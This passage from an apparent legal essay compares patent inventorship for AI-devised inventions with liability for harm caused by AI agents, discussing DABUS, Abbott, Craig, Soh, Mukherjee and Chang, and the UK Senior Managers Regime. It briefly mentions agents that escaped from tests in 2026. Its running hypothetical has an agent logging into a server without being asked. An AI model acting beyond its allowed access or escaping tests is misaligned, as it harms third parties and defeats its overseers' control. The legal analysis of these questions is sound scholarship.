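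The rulings are more useful as evidence of a shared premise, that an AI system is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce started from the same premise when it considered harm. However, neither side in the British case disputed it, so the judges never had to defend it. The premise is also not enough for Carys, because it rules out suing the agent but does not make anyone else liable.

Finally, legislators could use the rulings as a model even if they find no principle in them. The useful part is that a patent office withholds a patent until the application names a human inventor. A government could similarly bar a company from running certain AI agents until someone has accepted responsibility for them, which is roughly what Britain plans for self-driving cars.

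A liability rule could keep the patent rule's practice of withholding permission until somebody meets the conditions, but almost everything else would have to change. The legislature would want to let firms be the answerable party, choose that party by its control over the agent, and check that it could pay. It would also need to avoid the British result, in which an applicant who discloses the machine's role does worse than one who doesn't mention it. The DABUS rulings would contribute very little to such a rule, since driving licences and building permits already withhold permission in the same way.

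### Attempts to treat the fields together

Some scholars think that inventorship and liability raise the same problem. In *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott (2020) proposes that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour, a principle he calls "AI legal neutrality". In one of his examples, a chatbot and an employee cost the retailer Sephora the same before tax, but the chatbot is cheaper after tax because employers pay wage taxes only on people. Sephora might then automate even if the chatbot is no better at the job.

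In patent law, neutrality means that an invention shouldn't lose protection because a machine devised it. Companies are vicariously liable for harm caused by their employees but not by their AI agents, which gives them a reason to automate, as does the tax saving from replacing employees. A neutral liability rule could help victims by making companies liable for harm caused by either.

Abbott's own proposal for accident law would help some defendants instead. If a supplier proved that its machine was safer than a careful person, the supplier would face claims in negligence rather than strict liability.

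Abbott does not want AI systems to have rights or legal personality. He also treats neutrality as a default that should not weaken accountability.

In *The Relational Robot*, Craig (2022) objects that neutrality depends on false equivalences between people and machines, and that the law should start from its own objectives. The objection is strong where harm is concerned. The threat of damages can make people and companies more careful because they have money to lose. Owen's agent has no money, so treating its behaviour like a person's achieves nothing until the law decides who pays. Neutrality doesn't determine whether the company or the developer should pay.

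Soh draws on research showing that people explaining an event tend to credit or blame whoever seems to be acting, and to overlook the circumstances. He illustrates this with *Miller v Jackson*, a 1977 case about cricket balls that kept landing in a couple's garden. On the same evidence, Lord Denning, who sided with the club, described the couple as newcomers who were no lovers of cricket, while one of the judges who held the club liable described balls "falling like thunderbolts from the heavens".

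Soh finds the same pattern in defamation cases about search engines. Judges who didn't hold the company responsible for its search results tended to stress that software had produced them without human input, while judges who did tended to stress that people had designed the software to produce such results. He argues that in the Australian DABUS case, Justice Beach adopted the campaign's account of an autonomous machine without evidence for it.

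He would require anyone who claims their system acted autonomously to prove it. The court should then consider everyone who shaped the system's behaviour and divide liability, where it can be divided, according to what each contributed. In Carys's case, those people would include Owen, whoever set up the company's network, and the developer.

The British DABUS rulings are the best evidence against giving descriptions this much weight. The judges accepted the description of DABUS as having worked alone, but Thaler lost largely because that description left him with no human inventor to claim through. Soh acknowledges that differences between statutes and between the facts of cases also explain the results.

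His account of the technology has dated too. He wrote that AI systems could not act beyond what people had programmed them to do, though he limited his argument to the systems of the time. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 did things nobody had asked for. But people had chosen the agents' tasks, safeguards and network access, so his advice to look at those choices still applies.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, make the most ambitious attempt to cover both fields. They argue that modern agents behave partly at random, change in response to their users and adapt to new tasks, so after enough exchanges nobody can separate the human's contribution from the machine's. At that point, they say, the law should treat the two contributions as equivalent instead of trying to trace their origins. They call this "functional equivalence" and present it as a practical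 default, without claiming that people and machines are morally equal.

In patent law, the inventor would be the human who organised the AI-assisted work, checked the result and turned it into a working invention. That person would also have to tell the patent office about the AI system's role. Owen could qualify by testing the valve and building one, even if the idea for the groove came entirely from the agent. Mukherjee and Chang accept that American law would have to change to allow this.

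For harm, they suggest strict liability for developers in high-risk fields and wider liability for organisations that use AI, reduced for those that can show they followed good practice. For smaller and more common harms, they propose no-fault funds like the American programme for vaccine injuries. Such a fund could pay Carys without proof that Owen was careless.

The main weakness of functional equivalence is that somebody would still have to decide what counts as meaningful human involvement, which is the question it was meant to avoid. In copyright, for example, the proposal would presume human authorship unless there was clear evidence that the AI system worked without "meaningful human orchestration", yet it rejects tests of "meaningful control" because they require the same judgment.

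Origins are also easier to trace than the theory suggests, at least in cases like Owen's. Someone reading the log could probably tell who proposed the groove and how the agent got into the server. Mukherjee and Chang themselves want researchers to log human–AI work on a large scale and estimate how much each side contributed. They also mention a more conservative approach, developed in *Operational Agency* (2026), which treats an AI system's goals, predictive abilities and safety features as evidence of human fault. That approach makes sense only if people can trace what happened reasonably well.

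Their proposals also keep the main difference between the fields. The patent right starts with a human who organised the work, while most of the liability falls on firms.

### A human or a firm

If the law names somebody for what an agent does, it could name either Owen or the company. For compensation, the company is the better choice because it is more likely to have money and insurance, it decides how much to spend on precautions, and it will still be there if Owen changes jobs.

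A rule that accepted only human names, as patent law does, would encourage a company to name someone junior. That person could become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking most of the blame for a system they barely controlled. Soh thinks this happens when the law focuses on individual wrongdoers, such as drivers.

Mukherjee and Chang give the example of *People v. Riad*, in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash. The example is debatable, because drivers using Autopilot must watch the road and be ready to brake. Owen might be a clearer case. He was asleep when the agent logged in to the server, and if the company's IT department controlled the agent's network access, he couldn't have restricted that access even while awake.

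Naming only the company has a drawback too, because the people who run it may treat damages and fines as a business expense. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, is an attempt to prevent this. Regulators must approve people before they take certain senior jobs, and each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager, but only if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

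For example, in 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly.

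Abarca was not in a moral crumple zone. He had a senior job with authority over the system, he knew in advance what he was responsible for, and the regulator fined him for his own failings rather than for the whole breakdown. The bank, not Abarca, compensated the customers. A named human can therefore be useful alongside a firm, provided they have real power over the system and are judged on how they use it.

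Under that arrangement, the company would pay Carys, and a director would answer for the rules on using agents. Owen would answer to his employer for any carelessness. But the Senior Managers Regime depends on regulators who approve people and investigate failures, and a company that makes garden pumps has no such regulator. The arrangement also assumes that there is a company. If Owen were self-employed, he might be the inventor, the applicant, the owner of the patent and the person Carys sues.
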